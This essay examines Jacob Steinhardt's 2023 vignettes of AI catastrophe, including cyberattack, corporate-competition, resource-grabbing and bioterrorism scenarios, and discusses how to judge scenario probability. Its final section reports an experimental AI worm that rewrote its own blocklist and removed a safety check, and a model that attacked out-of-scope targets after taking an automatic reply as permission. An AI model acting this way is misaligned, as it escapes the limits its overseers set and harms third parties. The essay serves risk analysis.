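# Plausible tail-risk scenarios from advanced AI: cyberattacks, economic competition and bioterrorism

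## The four stories of 2023 and the AI system they assume

An AI catastrophe scenario, or vignette, is a short, specific story of how a future AI system could cause a disaster. People write these stories to examine causes. They are easier to check than a general worry about powerful machines because they have to specify who does what, with which system, and why nobody stops it in time, and readers can check each step against evidence. The disasters are tail events, which have a low probability and very large consequences.

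In November 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published four scenarios of AI catastrophe in a blog post called "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives: Four Vignettes". By catastrophe he meant human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the permanent loss of key infrastructure. Steinhardt was worried about very capable AI systems even without specific scenarios, but he thought that concrete cases would test his beliefs. After looking into the details and talking to biologists, a security researcher and some systems engineers, he found the hacking and biological steps harder than he had expected, and he moderately lowered his estimate of the overall danger.

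In the first story, a curious user tells an AI system to collect every fact about physics it can find and leaves it running for weeks. The habit of collecting information grows stronger than the system's safety training. The system breaks into other computers to get more processing power, then disables power grids and communication networks so nobody can shut it down.

The second story takes months to years. Competing companies hand their business decisions to AI systems and make those systems as ruthless as the law allows. Eventually one company makes its system too ruthless, and the system tries to eliminate all competitors. The system sells cheap household robots by the hundred million, each with a hidden weapon.

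In the third story, a government uses an AI system for a cyberattack on a single target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The system makes smaller versions of itself to fit the machines it infects. Some of these versions lose the instruction to attack only that target, and they spread until people can no longer use any digital device. In the fourth, a terrorist group steals an AI model that understands biology, recruits a few trained biologists and spends two years making a virus that could kill a large part of humanity.

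Steinhardt found the competition and cyberattack stories the most plausible, then the resource-gathering story, then the bioterrorism story. He thought none of them likely as written, because each is too specific, but he gave each a 3% to 20% chance that something like it is possible at all. In the two he found most plausible, people push an AI system toward aggressive ends and the system then goes further than they intended.

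Steinhardt had defined misuse and misalignment on 31 October 2023, in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter that looks as if it came from your bank. Misalignment means that the system's behavior persistently departs from what its developers or users want. Something similar happens with people when a call center pays its staff for short calls and they hang up on difficult customers. Steinhardt's example is a neural network whose designers told it to maximize traffic speed on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway but made traffic worse overall.

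A drive is a coherent pattern of behavior, acquired in training, that pushes toward some outcome across many situations. House cats, for example, hunt birds even when well fed, because evolution gave them a drive to hunt. A single invented fact from a chatbot is only unwanted behavior, but if the chatbot keeps insisting on it and tries to convince the user, Steinhardt counts that as an unwanted drive. The distinction matters for the stories because a drive persists and may withstand attempts to correct it.

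Last, an agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A program that compares fares, buys the ticket and enters the trip in your calendar is much more of an agent than a chatbot that only lists flights. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contrasts agents with hammers and toasters, which do nothing until someone uses them.

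### GPT2030++

All four stories assume an AI system that did not exist in 2023. Steinhardt had described most of it that June in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast of what a successor to OpenAI's GPT-4 would be able to do if someone trained it in 2030. He took the measured rate of progress in each area and extended it, with allowances for slowdowns. For the stories he added one more ability, the last in the list below, and called the result GPT2030++. It has:

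1. superhuman programming and hacking skills;
2. superhuman persuasion skills;
3. superhuman skill at the conceptual side of protein design, which means having good hypotheses and partly planning experiments, but not doing the laboratory work;
4. the ability to copy itself, given the computers to run on;
5. the ability to pass on what one copy learns to all the others;
6. thinking speed five times that of a human;
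7. human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world.

The first six were roughly his median forecast for 2030. His median for a system with all seven was 2035, with some uncertainty about the speed.

Items 4 to 6 make the system dangerous in a way that a very clever person is not. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* estimates that the organization that trains such a model will own enough hardware for it to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, that work would take 2.4 months. The organization can also replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times faster, which reduces total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that runs at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed and do a day's thinking in minutes.

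### How far systems had come by late 2026

A trained model is a file, and whoever has the file and the hardware can start another copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can copy those models. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees such steady progress in open-weight models that he expects attempts to block access to dangerous advice to fail eventually (*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). In the stories, the system copies itself onto machines whose owners would object, which is harder because it also has to break in and find hardware that can run it.

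Shared learning exists in a slower form than Steinhardt pictured. He imagined a million copies that each learn from their users and continuously pool the lessons, adding up to 2,500 human years of learning per day. As far as outsiders can see, developers instead train a new model and then run many copies of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Every copy of a new model starts with the same lessons, but new lessons arrive in batches a month or two apart.

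*What will GPT-2030 look like?* uses a human thinking rate of 380 words per minute, so five times human speed is 1,900. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370 words per minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 about 1,200. In a more recent comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), expert debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems averaged 294 words and answered with a delay of under a second. That comparison overstates the AI systems' advantage in thinking speed, since people think faster than they type. These figures also don't measure quality, and Steinhardt warned against picturing a sped-up human.

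The same experiments are the best available evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people acting as persuaders shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for a top prize of £1,000.

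Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them, among other things, what the AI would have written in their place. They gained one point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. When the researchers slowed the AI down, holding it to about 51 words per message and 92 seconds of writing time, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

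So item 2 holds for text conversations with strangers, and the advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. That fits Steinhardt's reasoning fairly well, because he expected superhuman persuasion to come from practice on millions of users rather than from special eloquence. In his competition story, however, AI systems convince company owners and much of society that ruthless acts serve the greater good, and a 14-minute chat about a policy proposal is weak evidence that they could do this.

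The usual measure of how well AI systems program and plan is the time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

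Hacking by AI is no longer a forecast. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile incidents in 2026 in which autonomous agents broke into computer systems. These incidents don't settle whether AI systems hack better than the best human teams.

Protein design is harder to judge from public evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that by 2023 specialized programs were already better than people at predicting protein structures, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on protein design and structure prediction. Steinhardt imagined a single system that combines such skill with a command of the scientific literature. Such a system would do only the intellectual work of a biological attack, and Barak points out that an attacker also needs materials, production and a way to avoid detection.

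That leaves planning, decision-making and understanding of the world, on which the evidence is mixed. The general trend in METR's measurements looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

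The bigger problem is which tasks the measure includes. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, progress continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that plans a takeover over several years would need a good deal of this sort of judgment, and nobody can train it on takeovers with checkable answers.

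Still, parts of the 2023 forecast for 2030 already look slow. Steinhardt guessed that by then an AI system would run experiments and write them up while researchers gave direction and judged the results. METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026, as The Indian Express summarizes it, describes something close to that. Researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on benchmarks at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Users of the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, and the much smaller gain on benchmarks is a reason to be wary of it.

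### Other collections of scenarios

Several other authors have written such stories for different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to give a wide audience a systematic overview, so they sorted the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational accidents and rogue AI, and used stories to help readers picture each. Their bioterrorism story, in which an extremist group obtains a leaked model, resembles Steinhardt's, and they deliberately kept it vague. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, to win public support for preventing them.

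AI 2027, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives dates for a scenario in which each generation of AI agents helps build the next, until a badly misaligned one deceives its makers about its successor. People can check those dates, and in late 2026 they disagreed about the result. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings at Anthropic to show progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds from data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems are handling far shorter tasks than the scenario predicted, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right about what they measured, because benchmark scores and everyday research are different things.

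*The future of AI*, a collection from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is written for policymakers who want to test their plans against more than one future. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it. One scenario is a plateau, in which progress stalls and AI is used for useful but narrow jobs.

Barak had another reason to compare bad futures, which is that preventing one can make another worse. Tight control over powerful models may keep them from terrorists, but it also concentrates power among those who control them. He covers misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states. If AI does turn out badly, he guesses it will be through a "hot mess", in which job losses, smaller attacks, distrust and an arms race add up to disaster with no single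 cause. If he is right, Steinhardt's four stories leave out the most likely way for things to go wrong, because each follows one system to one disaster.

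## Possible, plausible and probable: what a scenario can show

Steinhardt wasn't forecasting, so leaving out the most likely disaster is not the serious fault it would be in a forecast. People who argue about such scenarios are often arguing about different claims.

Take a story from ordinary life. On a Tuesday in May, while you are at the dentist, a burglar picks the lock on your back door and takes your laptop. Someone who tells you this could be claiming any of four things:

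1. The story is coherent. No part of it contradicts another.
2. It is feasible. A burglar with ordinary tools can open that lock.
3. Something like it is likely. Sooner or later somebody will probably break into your home.
4. This exact story is likely, including the Tuesday and the dentist.

A detailed burglary scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as described, but the general risk of burglary leads many people to buy better locks. Showing that a break-in is possible also takes different evidence from showing that it is probable. A locksmith can judge whether a lock can be opened, but the likelihood of a break-in also depends on how many burglars work in the area.

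The feasibility of an AI catastrophe always depends on what system is assumed. A skeptic who thinks nobody will build GPT2030++ for fifty years can still agree that it could do what Steinhardt describes, and someone who expects it next year can think the world's defenses would hold.

### What the 3% to 20% means

Steinhardt's figure of 3% to 20% is the chance that something like each scenario is possible, given that GPT2030++ already exists. In the burglary example, this would be the chance that a burglar could pick the lock. He added in a note that for one of his scenarios to happen, a system of that level must also attempt it and succeed.

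Steinhardt puts a probability on whether a scenario is possible because he doesn't know, even though the answer is either yes or no. For example, he asked a security researcher how many computers an attack could take over and got an answer with very large margins of error. Security has improved so much since the big outbreaks of the past that infecting a large fraction of the world's computers may be fundamentally impossible, but nobody yet knows whether a strong enough attack could still do it.

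To estimate the chance of a disaster from Steinhardt's figure, we need at least two more numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the cyberattack story has a 10% chance of being possible. If it is possible, there is a 50% chance that a capable system attempts it, and an attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of the disaster is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. A reader who instead took 3% to 20% as the chance of each disaster, and treated the four stories as independent, would get an 11% to 59% chance of at least one disaster, a forecast Steinhardt never made.

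"Plausible" causes even more trouble than "possible" because researchers don't agree on what it means. The word is popular in scenario planning, in which companies and governments write several different futures and test their plans against each. Many planners prefer it to "probable" because they think probabilities make people rely too much on what has already happened. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, found that some researchers treat the plausible as a wider category that includes the probable, while others call a story plausible when it fits what has happened before.

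To test how people use the word, they then recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the causes behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with the current figures. Each person gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and another "surprising" ones.

The average gap between the high and low house prices was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", depending on how complex the diagram was, £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising". The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was just large enough to be statistically significant. For COVID-19 deaths, those two words made no reliable difference. "Surprising" again drew a wider range, although the spread of the answers suggests that a few enormous ones accounted for much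 of the increase. The participants weren't experts in either subject. Still, anyone who calls an AI catastrophe scenario plausible should expect many readers to think it fairly probable.

Steinhardt used the word more practically. To make each story "somewhat plausible", he left out simpler versions that people would easily spot and stop. A plausible story in this sense is coherent, feasible with the assumed system as far as anyone can tell, and able to survive the obvious countermeasures, though it can still be very improbable.

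### Chains of steps and alternative routes

A scenario is a chain of events, so the conjunction rule applies to it. Under this rule, the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983).

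Suppose a scenario needs five independent steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though each step is more likely than not. Adding a sixth step at 70% lowers the chance to about 12%.

People tend to average the probabilities of the steps instead of multiplying them, so a likely detail seems to make up for an unlikely one. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. Each added detail can increase the total number of bits but never reduce it. For example, a claim with a 1 in 2 chance has one bit of improbability and an independent claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four, so together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance of both being true.

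Alternative routes to the same outcome have the opposite effect. Suppose there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. Someone who studied only one route could correctly estimate its risk at 2%, but would understate the total risk by a factor of nine if they treated that figure as the total.

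A story with five steps at 46% each has a 2% chance of coming true. With ten such stories, the chance that at least one comes true is 18%, the same total risk as before. Both calculations assume independence, which real steps and routes seldom have. A critic can therefore show that a scenario is very unlikely without showing that the danger it illustrates is much smaller. One well-told story also can't establish the size of that danger, which depends on how many other routes exist and how likely they are.

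Steinhardt showed his bioterrorism story to two biologists, who leaned toward thinking that the exact story was infeasible, though not clearly so. But they thought other scenarios, which he left out to avoid giving anyone ideas, were more feasible and could lead to a virus that kills 1% to 10% of the world's population. Their feedback made his particular story seem less likely, but the general worry about engineered viruses remained, though somewhat reduced.

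Tversky and Kahneman saw the same problem with scenarios in general. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate that probability. One reason is that scenarios work well for outcomes that result from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, but poorly for the failure of a careful plan, which can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. A developer's effort to keep an AI system safe is a careful plan, so single scenarios will tend to make its failure look less likely than it is.

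### Why detail makes a story feel more likely

The other reason works in the opposite direction, because adding a specific cause to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake, even though the first category includes the second.

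Professionals did no better. In July 1982 the two psychologists asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts and many of whom used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

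Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. On a charitable reading, those who saw only the suspension may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland, an important route to it. One of the better arguments for writing scenarios is that they can remind people of such routes. Yudkowsky similarly argued that the forecasters should have asked how likely the two countries were to break off relations for any reason, and then looked for reasons.

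But forgetting can't explain the errors people make with both versions in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, errors dropped to 29%, so the causal link between age and heart attacks seems to explain many of the errors. People also made this kind of error when they could win money. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65% of the players bet on a sequence of colors that was the same as another option but with one extra color at the front, which made it less likely to win.

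Adding a motive to a story can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. In another experiment, students read about a mild-mannered businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. When the same possibility included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability. The drives in Steinhardt's stories have a similar effect. An AI system's break-in to other computers seems more likely when it is explained by a drive to acquire information. But that drive is an additional premise that needs its own evidence.

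Later research suggests that the effect is real but depends on the material. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people, repeating a 2001 study that Kahneman did with one of his critics (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. One group estimated how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and gave an average of 9.9. Another group estimated how many are bank tellers and feminists, and gave an average of 18.8.

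The critic had argued that people misread "and", so the researchers also tried the wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The answer was about the same, 19.6. With James, a dropout from a bohemian family, the effect disappeared. People thought 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiment used personality sketches, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts about wars or AI systems.

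It also casts some doubt on the popular remedy of asking about numbers of people instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in percentages, 65% of people made the error. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did, and adding a question about how many were over 55 reduced that to 11%. The Linda question was also about 100 people, but people still made the error. This may be because the health survey let people compare both numbers, while each person in the Linda experiment saw only one. Readers of a scenario usually see only one version too. They get the full story and have to think of the shorter version, "this happens for any reason", for themselves.

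AI-risk stories have been tested less. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's honours thesis, in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one short story about a harm such as deepfakes, a dangerous chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Half of the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics. Every story raised concern about AI, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling was the chemical-weapon story with a single victim, which was also the only one about a hypothetical future rather than a news report. The study measured how worried people were, not how likely they thought the harm was. Still, its results suggest that an author would choose different details to frighten people than to inform them.

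### Tests of a good scenario

Readers who know about these effects still need a way to tell a careful scenario from a gripping one. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, offers help in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and to see where the story breaks down. Most of its questions work equally well on a story in which the world gets worse.

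A scenario writer should first say what the AI system can do, because otherwise he can give it a new power whenever the plot needs one. Steinhardt's list of seven abilities works well because readers can check each one against real systems and object when a story needs an eighth. Even long, careful scenarios can hide an assumption about what the AI can do. *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that AI 2027 implicitly lets the leading AI gain godlike economic and destructive powers very quickly. Buterin sets aside when superintelligent AI will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default, and readers can doubt the assumption about power whatever the answers are.

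People in the story should also follow their incentives. The AI Futures Project suggests asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. Real people and governments often fail to act in their own interest, through ignorance or because they can't coordinate. The project allows for such failures but wants the writer to explain them.

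Steinhardt's stories vary in plausibility. His competing companies behave as one would expect, each making its AI as ruthless as it can without creating obvious problems. His resource-gathering story is weaker because it starts with one curious user. A system that capable would have millions of users, many of them doing similar things, so smaller break-ins should come first. The company selling the system would then have a strong reason to fix it. Steinhardt needs to explain why these warnings never came or why nobody acted on them.

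Steinhardt made two choices that make the AI's task harder, so that his stories don't depend on defenders who overlook the obvious. He decided against having the AI take over its own developer's data center, where he estimates it could run millions of copies of itself, because operators watch such centers closely and would probably notice. In the published story, the AI instead takes over smaller data centers or large numbers of personal computers, and can run only thousands of copies. He also rejected a story in which a clever enough AI designs a biological weapon just by thinking, since real laboratories depend on years of accumulated skill and equipment.

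The scenario's timeline also has to be feasible. While writing a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the AI Futures Project realized that a solid agreement would need technology to check that both sides were complying, much of which didn't exist yet. It added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology. An essay that simply recommended a treaty wouldn't have needed to include that step.

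Authors can't do all of this alone, because a step that looks easy to an outsider may be the hardest part. Systems engineers told Steinhardt that a large AI system spread over ordinary people's computers would run about a thousand times less efficiently than on specialized hardware. He hadn't allowed for this in his basic estimate of how many copies the system could run. He consulted only a handful of specialists and chose them himself, but he published their disagreement with him.

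Finally, a scenario's author should mark which details are essential. The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios do this badly. A story follows one path through the future, and a sentence such as "then, with 38% probability, the government nationalizes the company" would ruin it. So readers can't tell guesses from well-supported claims, and debates get stuck on minor details. The project recommends using footnotes and supplements to make these distinctions.

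Steinhardt's competition story shows what such a note could contain. The story depends on the claim that competition makes companies hand over decisions to their AI systems and loosen the limits on them. It doesn't need its most memorable detail, the household robots with hidden weapons, because an AI system with enough money and control over industry might find some other source of force. A reader could therefore refute the story by showing that companies keep control of their decisions, but not by dismissing the robots, which are only a weak example. Yudkowsky's version of this test is to take each detail separately and ask how the author knows it, for example why a story has China, rather than another country, break an arms treaty.

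### Gary Marcus's objection to AI 2027

The best-known attack on an AI scenario comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls the forecast a "house of improbable longshots" and applies the conjunction rule to it. He supposes that the story needs eight independent things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance that all eight happen is then 0.05⁸, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (about one in 26 billion). He also objects that the forecast includes no estimate of how likely other futures are, and that it relies on narrative technique where it should use forecasting. He mentions the Linda problem to explain why readers find the story convincing anyway.

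The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If each of the eight steps had a 50% chance, the result would be 0.4%, a hundred million times higher. Marcus gives no evidence for a 5% chance at each step, and he assumes the steps are independent only for simplicity. The first step he discusses is AI that truly advances AI research by the end of 2025. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic from October 2025 on makes 5% look low for that step, even if AI caused only part of it.

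Marcus also mixes two ways a step can fail, by coming late and by never happening. He writes at one point that if a long shot doesn't arrive on time, the timeline moves back, and at another that if any single step doesn't happen, the whole scenario falls apart. A late step makes the dates wrong but leaves the danger in place, while a step that never happens could remove the danger. Marcus counts both as the end of the scenario when he arrives at his tiny number. He later reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of the scenario's creators had moved its dates back, which is a failure of the first kind.

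So the calculation mostly refutes the exact story with its exact dates, which was never likely. Marcus doesn't rule out human-level AI within ten years, and he thinks society is badly unprepared for it.

Marcus's other objections are stronger because they don't depend on invented probabilities. He finds almost no explanation in AI 2027 of how anyone builds its series of ever more capable systems. One system improves by training on data that AI produces. Marcus says this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do it for questions such as what a war or a tariff will lead to. METR's finding that progress continues mainly on tasks with checkable answers gives this argument about feasibility some support. The main text also reads as if superhuman programming by 2027 were settled, but Marcus points out that only one of the three forecasts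 in the scenario's appendix gives it at least a 50% chance.

Defenders of AI 2027 reply that its detail was meant to provoke this kind of criticism. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and hoped the story would be concrete enough for people to call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt thought the forecast was far off and published his own predictions so that others could hold him to them. In an answer to its critics, the AI Futures Project stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll in 2027. Readers can check that figure against the poll, which they couldn't do with a general warning that the public may not pay enough attention to AI.

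The AI Futures Project admits that this reply has a weakness. Readers can correct a scenario only if they examine it, and many will just remember the ending. Writers may also overestimate how likely their own scenarios are, because they have spent months imagining them in detail and people judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The project's remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points and to favor policies that would also work in futures nobody has written about.

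The experiments suggest that a detailed story should have made catastrophe seem more likely to Steinhardt, but his estimate went down, which is encouraging. He is one person reporting on his own beliefs, but he had a good reason to lower his estimate, because specialists had examined particular steps. That method works only where somebody has the relevant experience. An engineer could tell him how slowly a large model would run on home computers, but nobody could say with the same confidence whether a habit of collecting information would grow stronger than a system's safety training, because no one had ever built such a system.

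## A cyberattack that spreads beyond its target

Steinhardt's cyberattack story has closer precedents than his other three. Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help, have gone around the world several times. The worm in his story is an AI system that can work out a new attack for each machine. As a chain of premises, the story looks like this:

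1. A government uses an AI system that copies itself to attack a large but clearly limited target.
2. Training gives the system a drive to copy itself.
3. Some copies lose the instruction to stay within the target.
4. Those copies spread faster than the others and become the dominant strain.
5. They infect a large fraction of all computers and smartphones.
6. People never manage to rebuild, because the system finds a way into every new device.

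If every premise except the last holds and people rebuild within a month, the result would probably be the most expensive computer failure in history, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe in Steinhardt's sense, which requires a permanent loss.

### Why a government would release such a weapon

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives two reasons for governments to build AI systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. First, many states already attack or threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because civilian suffering gives them leverage. Second, an automated weapon could strike back even after an enemy had destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet, which would appeal to small powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states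 field these weapons before testing them properly, though in 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

One government has already released a worm that spread far beyond its target, without any AI. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine in June 2017 with a program called NotPetya. Within hours it had reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar put the combined cost of NotPetya and WannaCry, a worm from the month before, at more than $14 billion. Neither program could adapt to the systems it encountered.

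It's harder to explain why the government would let the AI itself spread. A state with its own data centers could run the AI at home and have it direct ordinary malware, so that operators could still shut it off. In Steinhardt's story, the AI runs extra copies on victims' machines to search for more targets, but a state attacking a single company, as North Korea attacked Sony, could rent or buy more computers instead. A state that expects to lose its connection has a better reason to let the AI spread, because a weapon that takes orders from home would be useless without that connection. Letting the AI spread is therefore more believable for a weapon of last resort than for the limited attack Steinhardt describes.

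### Whether the limits would hold

AI systems have become much better at the individual tasks involved in copying themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's caveat that these abilities appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model did anything harmful on its own.

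Those tests measure ability, but the scenario also requires a system that is driven to copy itself. In Steinhardt's story, it has this drive because the government trains it to copy itself and rewards it for doing so. Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current models show only "bounded misalignment": they may break a rule to finish a task, but they don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, many stories about scheming AI systems become less likely, but Steinhardt's is hardly affected because copying is part of the system's task.

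In Steinhardt's scenario, the copies lose their limits through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. A small copy could learn to spread without learning the limits if they rarely mattered in its training examples. But distillation could just as easily damage the ability to hack, in which case the faulty copies would not spread.

A careful government could also put the limit in ordinary program code instead of relying on the AI to remember it. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had infected roughly 100,000 computers by late September 2010, about three months after its discovery, according to the security company Symantec. Its destructive part stayed inactive on nearly all of them because its code checked where it was running.

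This protection is weaker when an AI system can edit its own program. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge built an experimental AI worm and released it on an isolated test network. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being asked. When a faulty check crashed some of its copies, the worm removed the check and tried again.

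AISI has measured how often AI models attack targets outside their assigned task. In tests published on 28 September 2026, it gave models a security task in a simulated environment and watched for supply-chain attacks on outside targets. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its public release and with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

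After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

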